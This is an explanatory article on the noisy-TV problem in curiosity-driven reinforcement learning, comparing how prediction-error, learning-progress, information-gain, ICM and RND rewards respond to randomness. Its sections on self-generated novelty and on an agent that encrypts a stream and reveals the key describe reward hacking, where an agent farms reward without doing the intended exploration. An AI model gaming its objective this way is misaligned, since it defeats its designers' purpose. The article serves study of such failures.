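# Noisy-TV attraction and self-generated novelty in curiosity-driven reinforcement learning

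## Curiosity rewards and the noisy TV

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. In curiosity-driven reinforcement learning, the agent also rewards itself for observations that it cannot yet predict or has not seen before. Researchers use such rewards mainly where the task itself gives little feedback. An agent rewarded for unpredictable observations can keep earning reward from a source of pure randomness while learning nothing. Researchers call this well-known weakness the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment about a television set. A related weakness appears when the agent's own behaviour produces the unpredictable or unfamiliar observations that it is rewarded for.

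### Agent, policy and return

Everything outside the agent is its environment, and time runs in discrete steps. At each step the agent receives an observation, often an image such as a video game frame, and picks an action. In one family of 3D mazes used for tests in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues, 2018), the agent has nine actions, eight for moving or turning and one for firing a gadget. The environment then returns a new observation and a number, the reward. An observation may not show the environment's whole state. For example, a player who sees one room does not see what is behind the door.

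The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, usually by giving each action a probability. Training adjusts the policy so that the agent can expect a larger return, which is the sum of its rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a single reward of 1 that arrives 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37. A reward of 0.05 at every step forever counts for 0.05 / (1 − 0.99) = 5, more than thirteen times as much. A small reward that never stops can therefore outweigh a large one that comes once, and this causes much of the noisy-TV problem.

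### Why researchers added a reward for curiosity

Extrinsic reward is reward supplied by the task. Standard reinforcement learning methods do well when it is dense, as with a running score in a video game, and badly when it is sparse, meaning zero at almost every step. *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning* (Savinov and Lillicrap, 2018) compares the sparse case to looking for a favourite cheese in a huge supermarket with no sign along the way of whether the last turn was right. Random exploration is unlikely to succeed in such cases. If only one sequence of ten actions reached the goal and the agent had nine actions to choose from at each step, a random attempt would succeed about once in 3.5 billion tries.

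Real tasks usually allow more than one route, but success by chance can still require a hopelessly long chain of lucky accidents. *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Oudeyer, 2018) describes a humanoid robot that should learn to push a ball it cannot reach. The robot can move a joystick that steers a toy crane, and the crane can push the ball. Most random arm movements never touch the joystick, so nearly every attempt earns zero reward. The learning algorithm works by comparing better attempts with worse ones, which it cannot do when nearly all of them score the same.

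An engineer could write a denser reward by hand, but this is hard to do well, and a plausible measure of progress can reward the wrong behavior. Oudeyer gives the example of a baby who wants a box of sweets on top of a piece of kitchen furniture. If the baby only reduces its distance to the sweets, it crawls to the foot of the furniture and reaches up without success. The route that works is to learn to stand, then fetch a chair, then climb, which at first leads away from the box. Oudeyer advises the baby to forget the sweets for some months and play.

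Intrinsic reward is an attempt to build that playfulness in. The agent computes it at every step, and the learning algorithm adds it to whatever the task pays:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{extrinsic}} + \beta \, r_t^{\text{intrinsic}}$$

where β sets how much curiosity counts. Sometimes researchers remove the extrinsic part altogether, to see what curiosity does alone.

There are two common ways to compute a curiosity reward. The first uses prediction error. The agent trains a forward model to predict the next observation from the current observation and the action, and the reward is the distance between the prediction and the actual observation. Neural networks generally predict better on inputs like those they trained on, so a large error suggests that the agent is somewhere unfamiliar. The second rewards unfamiliarity directly, for instance by counting visits or comparing each observation with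 a memory of earlier ones. The best-known methods of the late 2010s, ICM (the intrinsic curiosity module) and RND (random network distillation), both reward prediction error, but they predict different things. Later proposals reward learning progress, which is the improvement of the model, or information gain, which is the expected reduction in uncertainty about a specified unknown.

All of these quantities are proxies for what the designer wants, an agent that explores and eventually stumbles on the goal. Savinov and Lillicrap point out that ICM does not directly reward visiting new places, which is one way to collect surprise, and that the environment may offer others.

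### The television in the maze

In the noisy-TV thought experiment, an agent is in a maze that contains a valuable goal, and it has a remote control that switches a television to a random channel with every press. As Savinov and Lillicrap explain, the shows are new at first, and the agent's forward model fails to predict them. Even after the agent has seen every show on every channel, the model still cannot predict which one the next press will bring, so the agent keeps collecting reward for the model's errors. An agent that pursues surprise therefore ends up in front of the television permanently and never looks for the goal. Savinov and colleagues call this "couch-potato" behaviour.

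*Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) traces the noisy-TV problem, which predates its name, to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 papers. Those papers proposed prediction error as a reward and, soon afterwards, a correction for it. The 2021 paper also uses the more general term "stochastic trap". In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) implemented the thought experiment by putting a television in a simulated maze.

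The effect of a noisy TV depends on what it shows, more than the usual account suggests. If the TV has a fixed set of channels, its images become familiar but the next one stays unpredictable, so a reward based on memory should fade while a reward based on forward prediction should not. White static is worse because almost every frame is new to the agent. A method can therefore pass a test with a fixed set of channels and still fail with static.

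It also matters whether the agent has to act to produce the noise. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, distinguish a television that is already running from one that the agent turns on by pressing a button, and call the second action-triggered noise. Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2022), in *Curiosity in Hindsight*, add noise that covers the agent's view wherever it goes and whatever it does. This noise adds roughly the same reward to every choice, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer one place to another, though it may obscure useful differences in reward.

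A running television in one room gives a curious agent a reason to stay there. In an experiment from *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), the agent cannot influence the noise and can only choose how long to stay in the room that contains it. Noise triggered by the agent's own actions can travel with the agent. In some of the small grid worlds in *CIG* (2026), which proposes a reward based on information gain, the floor in the agent's field of view takes on new random colours each time the agent uses its "drop" action. The agent controls when the colours change but not which colours appear. The otherwise sensible precaution of rewarding the agent only for things its actions affect fails here, because its actions do affect the floor.

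### Uncertainty that data removes and uncertainty that stays

The television traps a curious agent because two kinds of uncertainty both cause prediction errors. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data and shrinks as the learner sees more. A newcomer to a supermarket does not know where the cheese is, but learns after a few visits. Aleatoric uncertainty is unpredictability that no further data would remove. Jarrett and colleagues illustrate it with a bet on a hidden roll of a die. A player who knows the rules bets on six and loses. The player could not have predicted the loss but can explain it afterwards, since the die must have shown one of the other five numbers, and further bets would teach the player nothing about how the game works. A player who does not know the rules could still learn something by betting again.

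Curiosity should reward the second player and not the first, but an agent observes only its total prediction error, not the causes. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists four causes of prediction error: too little data, real randomness, a model that lacks the necessary information or is too simple, and a training process that fails to find the best model available. Only error caused by too little data is a useful guide to exploration.

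The third and fourth causes blur the line between the two kinds of uncertainty. A simulated television usually gets its static from a pseudo-random generator, a deterministic program. Anyone who knew the program and its starting number could predict every pixel. An agent that learns from images has no realistic chance of doing this, so the static is effectively random to it. The same is true, less extremely, of anything too intricate for the agent's model. "Noise" here therefore means what a particular learner cannot learn, and a larger model or a better view of the environment can make some of it learnable.

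### Entropy

Entropy measures how much randomness a source contains. Its building block is surprisal. If a model gave an outcome probability *p*, the surprisal of that outcome is −log₂ *p* bits, so an outcome that was certain carries 0 bits and unlikely outcomes carry many. Entropy is the average surprisal of a source for an observer who knows the true probabilities:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

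Heads and tails on a fair coin each have probability ½ and surprisal −log₂ ½ = 1 bit, so the entropy is ½ · 1 + ½ · 1 = 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only about 0.47 bits, because its usual result has low surprisal. A television that picks among eight channels with equal probability has an entropy of 3 bits per button press. Static in which each pixel is independently black or white with equal probability has 1 bit per pixel, so a frame of 84 by 84 pixels, the image size in the maze experiments of Savinov and colleagues, has 7,056 bits.

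The same coin can involve both kinds of uncertainty. Someone who picks up an unfamiliar coin does not know whether it is fair. This uncertainty is epistemic, and a few thousand tosses nearly eliminate it. But if the coin is fair, each toss still has one bit of surprise, even after ten thousand tosses.

### Three ways for an agent to make its own novelty

The remote control is the simplest case of self-generated novelty, meaning unpredictable or unfamiliar observations caused by the agent's own actions. The agent triggers a random device that the environment already contains. The drop action that recolours the floor is another example, as a slot machine or a pair of dice would be. Because the randomness comes from an identifiable object, a designer who notices it can remove the object.

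An agent can also exploit randomness in its own movements, which can't be fixed by removing an object from the environment. Researchers who train agents on old Atari games often add "sticky actions" to stop an agent from succeeding by memorising one fixed sequence of moves. *See, Hear, Explore* (2020) describes the usual version, which repeats the agent's previous action with probability 0.25 at each step, regardless of the action it has just chosen. This hardly matters in the middle of a room. But if the agent walks up to a doorway and then chooses to step back, there is a 25% chance that it continues forward and a different room fills the screen. The outcome has about 0.81 bits of entropy, and the agent can return to the doorway and repeat the process.

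The remaining form needs no randomness, because an agent can itself make new things or patterns that its model must then learn. In the Atari game Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and each brick it hits disappears. Burda and colleagues observe in their large-scale study that a longer run of hits leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks. A good enough model could predict each pattern, yet the player keeps producing arrangements it has not met before. This is hardly a fault in Breakout, where making new patterns and playing well are nearly the same activity, but an agent in a maze that keeps firing its gadget at the walls, "creating interesting pictures for itself" as Savinov and colleagues put it, gets no nearer to the goal.

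Self-generated novelty is also the hardest form of the problem to prevent through reward design. A reward that perfectly distinguished noise from what the agent has yet to learn would be zero for the television and the doorway, but it would still be positive for new patterns the agent makes, because the agent can learn something from them. The agent can keep making new patterns, so the supply need not run out.

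### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers have six kinds of evidence on these behaviours. Calculations from a reward formula show how much reward a method gives for noise once its model is as good as it can be, though a real agent may never get that far. Theoretical arguments about idealised agents can show that a weakness lies in the objective itself, because such agents make no learning errors. When experimenters plant a noise source and compare runs with and without it, they can attribute the difference to the noise, but because they chose the noise, the result is weak evidence of how often such traps occur elsewhere. Tests of corrected rewards show whether a remedy works against the particular noise tested. Unplanned behaviour in ordinary games is the best evidence that the problem arises without an experimenter's help, but its explanations are less secure because researchers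 infer them afterwards from watching the agent. Experiments with people can show whether human curiosity has the same weaknesses, though the human reward formula is unknown.

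## What each reward formula pays for randomness

Two imaginary machines make the formulas easier to compare. The first is a lever that shows the same digit, 0 or 1, on every pull. Before the first pull, the agent cannot tell which digit it will be, so it gives each a probability of ½. The second is a fair coin with 0 on one face and 1 on the other. The agent does not know the coin is fair, so it starts with a uniform prior, meaning it considers every bias equally likely, from always showing 0 to always showing 1.

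The agent's uncertainty about the lever is all epistemic and disappears after one pull, while its uncertainty about the coin is partly aleatoric. A good curiosity reward would therefore be positive for the first pull and the early flips, and close to zero at both machines after that.

### Schmidhuber's first reward: prediction error

Schmidhuber (1991), in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*, rewarded a controller whenever its "world model", his term for a forward model, made a wrong prediction. One output unit of the model network learned to predict the size of the network's own error, and the controller learned to choose actions that raised that unit's activity. Schmidhuber expected the reward to regulate itself. The model would improve on whatever the controller showed it, the error would shrink, and the controller would become "bored"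 and move on. In its simplest form the reward is proportional to the squared distance between the prediction and what followed:

$$r_t = \lVert \hat{x}_{t+1} - x_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

This works for the lever because a model that predicts 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 on the first pull, whichever digit appears, and an error of 0 once it has learned the digit.

The coin is different, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose an outcome *X* has mean μ and variance σ², and the model predicts some number *c* before seeing it. Writing *X* − *c* as (*X* − μ) + (μ − *c*), squaring and averaging gives

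$$E[(X-c)^2] = \sigma^2 + (\mu - c)^2$$

because the cross term averages to zero. Training can shrink only the second part, by moving *c* towards μ. The first part does not contain *c*, so no amount of training affects it. The error therefore settles at the variance of the outcome. For the fair coin μ is 0.5, the best prediction is always wrong by exactly one half, and the reward stays at 0.25 per flip. With a discount factor of 0.99, an endless 0.25 is worth 25, a hundred times as much as the lever's single payment. For an image the variances of the pixels add up. Black-and-white static of 84 by 84 pixels, with black as 0 and white as 1, pays 7,056 × 0.25 = 1,764 per frame.

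Many later methods use surprisal instead of squared error. If the true probabilities of the outcomes are *p* and the model's are *q*, the average surprisal is

$$E[-\log_2 q] = H(p) + \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The sum on the right is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. Training removes this term and leaves *H*(*p*), the entropy of the source, so surprisal settles at 1 bit per flip for the coin and 7,056 bits per frame for the static.

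Squared-error and surprisal rewards are closely related. In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues treat squared error as the surprisal of a model that always predicts a bell curve of the same width, whose surprisal is the squared error times a constant, plus another constant. But the two rewards respond differently to the brightness of a noise source. If static flickers between black and a dark grey of 0.1 instead of white, its variance per pixel falls from 0.25 to 0.0025, and the squared-error reward falls a hundredfold. A surprisal reward that assigns a probability to each shade does not change, because the entropy is still one bit per pixel. Results for one reward at a given brightness therefore may not hold for the other reward.

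### Schmidhuber's second reward: improvement

Later the same year, Schmidhuber (1991) himself described in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* how the controller will keep collecting reward from the inherently unpredictable parts of its world "although it cannot be expected that the world model will improve". He connected this fault with a second problem, that a system that seeks out error has no reason to learn the easy parts of its world before those that are learnable but hard. He argued that solving both problems requires the system to learn something about the effects of further learning.

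His solution adds a second module, *C*, which learns how reliable the model's predictions are in each situation. It can keep a tally of how often the model has failed there, or it can be a network that learns, in small steps, to output the model's expected error. After each observation the model updates, then *C* updates, and the reward is the drop in the estimated error:

$$r_t = C_{\text{before}}(x_t, a_t) - C_{\text{after}}(x_t, a_t)$$

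Rises in the estimate count as negative reward, so the rewards at any one machine add up, before discounting, to the first estimate minus the last. Suppose *C* starts at 0.25 for both machines. At the lever the estimate falls to 0, so the agent earns 0.25 in total. At the coin it remains around 0.25, so the agent's total reward stays near 0 however long it stays there. If the formula counted only falls in the estimate, random fluctuations would produce reward forever.

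The starting estimate can change the sign of the total reward. If *C* starts at 0, meaning that the agent assumes it can already predict the coin, the total is −0.25, so the agent is penalized for learning that it can't. If *C* starts at 1, the total is 0.75.

Schmidhuber also proposed a version without error estimates. A network *H* learns the average change that the learning algorithm makes to the model's prediction in a given situation, and the reward is the size of that average change. With the coin, a 1 pushes the prediction up and a 0 pushes it down by about as much, so the average change is close to zero. With the lever, every update moves the prediction in the same direction, and the reward lasts until the model has learned the digit.

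He tested the improvement reward in a 100-state world that reacted to the agent partly at random and partly by fixed rules, and measured how well the model predicted the rule-based reactions. The model's error fell up to ten times faster than under random search, because the agent found the states where learning was possible and concentrated on them. He compared the method only with random search, so the test does not show how much of the gain came from the correction and how much from having a curiosity reward at all.

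### Progress measured on a single sample

Later researchers often use a simpler formula for learning progress. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, write it as

$$r_t = \log p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, \theta_t) - \log p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, \theta_{t-1})$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters before and after it has learned from observation *s*ₜ. The formula scores the update on the same observation that caused it. Elmoznino and colleagues write that this reward is zero for pure noise, because noise does not improve the model's predictions. That is true for an ideal learner after enough data, but a learner that keeps updating at a constant rate will go on earning reward from noise.

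A model that predicts 0.50 for the coin is already making the best possible prediction. When the coin shows a 1, the learning algorithm moves the prediction a tenth of the way towards 1, to 0.55. The squared error on that flip falls from 0.25 to 0.2025, and the agent receives the difference, 0.0475, as its reward. But the model has become slightly worse, since its average squared error on future flips has risen from 0.25 to 0.2525.

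The next flip does not cancel the mistake. If it shows a 0, the prediction moves from 0.55 to 0.495, the error on that flip falls from 0.3025 to about 0.245, and the agent earns another 0.0575. In general, with a step size α, the reward for an outcome *x* is

$$\alpha(2-\alpha)(x-p)^2$$

where *p* is the prediction before the update. This is never negative. Its long-run average is 2ασ², which for the fair coin and a step size of 0.1 is 0.05 per flip. That is a fifth of what plain prediction error pays, and it is just as permanent.

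One fix is to shrink the step size α as data accumulate. If α falls as 1/*n* after *n* flips, the reward falls at the same rate. An ideal Bayesian learner behaves roughly like this. After 100 flips with 50 of each digit, another 1 moves its predicted probability of a 1 from 0.500 to about 0.505, and the reward is 0.014 bit. But neural networks usually keep a learning rate above zero, because an agent's data change as it explores.

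The other fix is to score the update on outcomes the model did not use for that update. In the coin example this gives −0.0025 for the first update, and the long-run average is zero. Schmidhuber's module *C* does something similar by comparing averages over many errors. The drawback of using fresh outcomes is that the agent must either revisit the situation or wait for comparable observations.

### Information gain

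Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1995), in *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments*, took up the case in which the randomness is itself the thing to learn. Their agent wants to know the probability of each next state after each action in each state. It keeps a counter *c* of how often it has tried a given action in a given state, and estimates the probability *p*ₖ of each next state by the fraction of those tries that led there. Its first reward formula is the total change in these estimates after one more try:

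$$D = \sum_k \left| p_k^{\text{after}} - p_k^{\text{before}} \right|$$

If the fair coin has given equal numbers of heads and tails in *c* flips, one more flip changes each of the two estimates by 0.5/(*c* + 1), so *D* is 1/(*c* + 1), or about 0.01 after 100 flips. The reward shrinks because each new flip is a smaller part of the record. Unlike Schmidhuber's network *H*, the formula takes absolute values before any averaging, so the changes do not cancel and the reward never reaches zero.

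Two other versions measure the change in the entropy of the estimates and the KL divergence between the new estimates and the old. Storck and colleagues state that all three versions fall as 1/*c* when *c* is large, but for a fair coin only the first does. Small changes in the estimates barely affect entropy near its maximum, so the second typically falls as about 1/*c*^1.5. The third is about 1/(2*c*²). All three fade, so the difference affects how long the agent stays but not whether it leaves.

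The formulas give no reward for trying the lever. Its outcome is deterministic, so the estimates don't change after the first try, and Storck and colleagues set the reward for a first try to zero because there is no earlier estimate to compare with. The agent learns about the lever only because it sometimes acts at random.

The smaller test world has ten states and ten actions. The first nine states are deterministic, and in the tenth every action sends the agent to a random state. The curious agent learned to move to the tenth state as quickly as it could from everywhere else. This is correct here, though it looks like noisy-TV behaviour, because learning a deterministic outcome takes one try and learning the random state's probabilities takes many. At first the curious agent did much worse than random search, with a total error (measured by KL divergence) of about 68 against 3 after 1,024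 tries. By 16,384 tries it was ahead, and after 262,144 its error was 0.35 against 1.07. In a world with 100 states and 100 actions, random search needed 1.6 billion steps to reach an accuracy that the curious agent reached in 26 million.

The modern definition of information gain is Bayesian. The agent assigns probabilities to the possible ways its environment could work, and the gain from an observation is the KL divergence between those probabilities after the observation and before it. The expected gain has a convenient form:

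$$\text{expected gain} = H(\text{prediction}) - E_\theta[H(\text{outcome} \mid \theta)]$$

The first term is the agent's total uncertainty about the next outcome. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if it knew θ, the true workings of the environment, averaged over the values of θ it still considers possible.

For the lever, the first term is 1 bit and the second is 0, because knowing which digit the lever shows makes the outcome predictable. The reward is therefore 1 bit for the first pull and 0 for every later pull.

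For the coin, the first term is also 1 bit before the first flip, because the agent has no reason to favour either digit. The second term is the average entropy of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, which is 1/(2 ln 2), or 0.721 bit. The reward for the first flip is therefore 1 − 0.721 = 0.279 bit. The reward for the next flip falls to about 0.058 bit after ten flips with five of each digit, and to about 0.007 bit after a hundred evenly split flips. From then on it is roughly 0.72/*n* bit after *n* flips.

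Elmoznino and colleagues prove the same relationship in general for an ideal Bayesian predictor. Its expected surprisal equals the expected information gain plus the entropy of the noise. At the coin's first flip, the 1 bit of surprisal consists of 0.279 bit of information and 0.721 bit of noise. After a hundred flips split evenly between heads and tails, it consists of 0.007 bit of information and 0.993 bit of noise. A surprisal reward is the same in both cases, even though the later flip provides almost no information, which is the noisy-TV problem.

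Information gain requires the agent to keep probabilities over every way the environment could work, which is impractical in a video game. Elmoznino and colleagues ask whether the reward could instead be computed from a sequence model that has learned, across many environments, to predict the next observation from an agent's history. They prove that no reward using only a finite number of that model's predictions equals expected information gain in every environment.

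The researchers' own best candidate measures how much better the model predicts all later observations when it has seen the current one than when that observation is hidden. This avoids scoring an observation on itself, but it can still reward noise. Suppose a television picks a channel at random and stays on it for a while. Seeing the current channel helps to predict the next frame, even for an agent that knows exactly how the television works. The agent is therefore rewarded as if it had made progress, and this effect does not fade with experience.

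### ICM: error in features that reveal the action

With ICM, in 2017, Deepak Pathak and colleagues went back to prediction error and changed what the model has to predict. A network φ first converts each image into a short list of numbers, called features. It learns them by solving a different problem, which is to work out from the features of two successive images which action the agent took between them. A forward model then predicts the features of the next image, and the reward is its error:

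$$r_t = \lVert f(x_t, a_t) - \phi(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

φ is meant to keep what the agent can affect and drop the rest. Burda and colleagues note that features learned this way should in principle be unaffected by certain kinds of noise.

By the same calculation as before, the reward settles at the total variance of the features of the next image, given the current image and action. Noise therefore adds to the reward only if it enters the features. The picture on a television that runs by itself contains no information about the agent's action, so φ can leave it out, and the reward is zero if it does. But nothing in the training penalizes φ for keeping the picture, so φ may still encode it.

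Suppose the agent has a remote control with eight equally likely channels. To identify a button press from the change of channel, φ needs features that differ between channels. Say there are eight, one for each channel, with the current channel's feature equal to 1 and the rest 0. Each has a variance of ⅛ × ⅞, so the total reward settles at ⅞ per press. Here, the features contain noise because of the training that was meant to filter it out. Likewise, if flipping the coin is one of the agent's actions, the digit helps to identify that action, and a feature equal to the digit gives a reward of 0.25 forever.

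Filtering features by action may leave out important things that the agent cannot immediately affect, as Burda and colleagues point out. The features also keep changing during training, so the forward model's error can rise even when nothing new has happened.

### RND: error in copying a fixed network

Burda and colleagues, in the RND paper, removed forward prediction altogether. They take a neural network with random weights, the target network *f*, and never train it. A second network, the predictor, learns to give the same output as the target on the images that the agent has seen. The reward is the remaining difference on the newest image:

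$$r_t = \lVert \hat{f}(x_{t+1}) - f(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

The target's outputs have no meaning. The predictor only needs to learn them for familiar images and get them wrong for unfamiliar ones. Burda and colleagues mention earlier work in which even the error in predicting a constant zero served as an exploration bonus.

Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error and claim that RND removes two of them, randomness and an unsuitable model. RND removes randomness because the target always gives the same output for the same image, and the predictor receives that image too, so it does not have to guess which image comes next. RND removes the problem of an unsuitable model because researchers can choose a target that the predictor can represent, for instance by giving both networks the same architecture. The two remaining causes are too little data and a training process that fails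 to find the best predictor.

RND depends on the predictor's training being imperfect. Perfect training could find a copy of the target, and the reward would then be zero everywhere, including in places the agent has never seen. Burda and colleagues tested whether this happens using images of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor on a fixed number of images, a mixture of zeros and one other digit, and varied the share of the other digit. The error on new images of that digit fell as its share rose, so the predictor did not copy the target everywhere at once, although this is a small test with simple images.

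RND eventually stops rewarding the lever and the coin, because each has at most two images. The coin earns more reward at first because it has two new images and the lever has one. The RND reward also doesn't depend on what the agent knows about how things work. If the agent has already seen both digits on the coin, and the lever's image is one of those two, the first pull of the lever earns almost no reward, even though it gives the agent one bit of information.

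The table gives the reward for one try at each machine, assuming that the model starts by predicting 0.5 and that the coin has shown each digit 50 times after 100 flips. For the single-sample measure, the model's prediction moves a tenth of the way towards each outcome. The other numerical rows assume an ideal learner.

| Reward | Lever, first pull | Lever, after 100 pulls | Coin, first flip | Coin, after 100 flips |
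|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared prediction error | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Surprisal | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Progress on a single sample (squared error) | 0.0475 | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.05 on average |
| Change in estimated probabilities (1995) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Bayesian information gain | 1 bit | 0 | 0.279 bit | 0.007 bit |
| ICM, if a feature carries the digit | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
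| RND | high | near 0 | high | near 0 |

Burda and colleagues divide the RND reward by a running estimate of how much the intrinsic returns vary, which keeps the reward on a similar scale across games and stages of training. Once the rest of the environment is familiar, this division can enlarge the small errors that remain.

### Images that never repeat

The coin and the eight channels are easy for RND because their images repeat. Black-and-white static of 84 by 84 pixels has 2⁷⁰⁵⁶ possible frames, so the same frame will practically never appear twice. A reward of 1/√*n*, where *n* counts visits to the exact image, would therefore stay at its maximum. RND's reward for static can fall only if training on some frames also reduces its error on others.

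The experiment with handwritten digits suggests that this can happen, since new images of a familiar digit lost their novelty. But static has no recognisable shapes, and two frames share little beyond their overall appearance. According to *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (2025), RND relies on a predictor that matches the target only on images in its data and leaves a measurable error on unfamiliar ones. Whether a new frame of static counts as unfamiliar depends on the network.

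In 2018 Burda and colleagues suggested that the RND error is related to the variance of an ensemble, a group of networks that start from different random weights and train on the same data. The networks' predictions agree on familiar inputs and differ on unfamiliar ones. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, proved that half the expected squared RND error equals the ensemble's variance for infinitely wide networks that have finished training. They also showed that the distribution of errors matches exact Bayesian uncertainty with a specially constructed target, but not with the ordinary random one.

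The variance formula depends on which inputs the networks trained on, but not on the answers paired with them. The coin's randomness therefore disappears, because the variance doesn't depend on which image followed which. Static is still a weakness because its inputs are always new.

If the network treats all pairs of different static frames as equally similar, with similarity ρ (a frame's similarity with itself is 1), the formula of Zanger and colleagues implies that the error on a new frame falls as the agent watches more static, but only to a fraction 1 − ρ of its original value. For a very wide network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units without bias terms, and pixels that are randomly +1 or −1, ρ is 1/π, or about 0.32, so about 68% of the reward would remain.

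This figure holds only while there are far fewer frames than pixels. With many more frames, the small accidental overlaps between them reduce the predictor's error further. So in this idealised setting RND's bonus for static does fall, but much more slowly than its bonus for a television with eight channels. The calculation cannot predict how long a particular agent will watch, because real networks have finite width, often have convolutional layers that process static differently, and do not finish training on everything the agent has seen.

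In *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) point out that RND's reward is a distance without a fixed scale, not a count of visits. They add that its rate of decay with repeated visits is not well defined, because it depends on how the network learns. Their method instead draws a new target output from a normal distribution with a known mean and variance σ² each time the agent visits a state. The best predictor after *n* visits is the average of the *n* draws, and its expected squared distance from the true mean is σ²/*n*. The reward is therefore inversely proportional to the number of visits, so it decays predictably in states the agent revisits. But every frame of static is a first visit, so there the reward fades only as far as the predictor generalises from one frame to another.

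## Arguments about agents that make their own novelty

The coin and the static were already in the agent's environment, but a capable agent could also build a source of observations that suits its reward formula. A formula that assigns no reward to a coin may assign a large one to such a device. Theorists study this possibility mostly with idealised agents, and much of their disagreement comes from how much computing power they assume and what they count as worth knowing.

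### Compression progress

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, gave his learning-progress reward a more general form. The agent stores its whole history of actions and observations and keeps looking for a shorter description from which it could reconstruct every bit. Its reward is the number of bits it saves when its compressor improves:

$$r_t = C(p_t, h_{t+1}) - C(p_{t+1}, h_{t+1})$$

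Here *h* is the history, *p* is the compressor, and *C*(*p*, *h*) is the length of the compressed history in bits. Both terms use the same history, so the reward measures only the improvement in the compressor.

Rewarding compression progress deals with the noisy TV. An agent in a dark room can already compress its history almost completely, and an agent facing white noise can't compress its history at all. Neither makes progress, so Schmidhuber calls both situations boring. Data are interesting only while they contain a regularity that the agent can find but has not yet found.

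Schmidhuber argues that science and art both follow from this drive. In science, Newton's law of gravity is a short piece of code that shortens the record of every falling apple, and Einstein's general relativity shortened that record further by explaining deviations from Newton's predictions. In art, he equates the beauty of a face or drawing with how few bits a particular observer needs to store it, and the work is interesting while that number is still falling. At the October 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, he gave the example of a caricature artist who could represent Barack Obama's face in five lines (The New Atlantis, 2009).

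The magazine's reporter objected that even if simple equations for fractals lie behind a Jackson Pollock painting, people admire the painting and not the equations. The objection concerns compression as an account of human taste, and an agent could follow the drive whether or not people do.

Schmidhuber's description of the agent raises a more serious difficulty. The agent looks for ways of "finding or creating" regularities that it does not yet know but can learn. If creating them counts, the agent might do best by hiding a regularity and then uncovering it.

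### Encrypting a stream and revealing the key

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raised this objection in the questions after Schmidhuber's 2009 talk. He recounts this in MIRI's *AI Alignment*, the text of his 2016 talk. He agreed that science compresses observations, but argued that the reward would be highest for an agent that built a device to encrypt a stream of bits and later reveal the key.

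Suppose the device starts with a million 1s, encrypts them with a random 256-bit key and shows the result to the agent. With a good cipher, the agent can't tell this from a million coin flips, so its compressor stores about 1,000,000 bits. Then the device reveals the key. The agent can now describe the stream as a run of 1s of a certain length, encrypted with a certain cipher under a certain key. The key takes 256 bits and the length about 20, so the description takes about 276 bits and the agent's reward is about 999,724.

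In the first cycle the agent must also store the cipher's program, which might take a few thousand bits. After that, the only new thing in each cycle is another random key. The reward does not fade, because even if the agent knows exactly how the device works and is sure that the next stream will also be all 1s, it can't compress the stream until it has the key. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible keys, and a computer testing a billion billion per second would need more than 10⁵¹ years to try them all.

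No other source of data could do much better. The size of the compressed history changes for two reasons only: new data arrive, or the compressor improves. Over a lifetime that starts with an empty history, the rewards therefore add up to

$$\text{total reward} = \text{bits the data cost on arrival} - \text{bits the history takes at the end}$$

The agent earns the most reward from data that look random when they arrive and turn out to be simple. If the compressor never makes data longer, a million bits of input can earn at most a million bits of reward, and the device earns 99.97% of that. A new theory of gravity can shorten a huge number of old records at once, but only if those records previously took many bits to store, so the same limit applies.

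Schmidhuber estimates that storing human sensory experience takes about 100,000 bits per second, so a million bits is ten seconds of input. An agent with similar senses could run the device six times a minute for the rest of its life and earn almost the highest possible reward while learning only discarded keys.

Yudkowsky's general point was that when designers propose a goal, they think of the ways of achieving it that they would like, such as science and art, and overlook the ones that seem ridiculous. An agent that searches a different or larger set of plans will not overlook them.

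### Whether the objection depends on limited computing power

Moshe Looks, then at Google, examined a closely related objection that Steve Rayhawk had raised in 2009. In Rayhawk's version, a pseudo-random generator expands a secret seed of *n* bits into a sequence of 2*n* bits, and the agent then gets access to the seed. The seed halves the storage the agent needs for the sequence, and the agent can make the saving as large as it likes by increasing *n*.

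Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, showed that the gain from being told the seed depends on how the agent counts computing time when it measures a description. If computing time doesn't count, the shortest description can be a program that tries every seed until one reproduces the start of the sequence, and then generates the rest. The agent could have had this program from the beginning, so it gains nothing from being told the seed.

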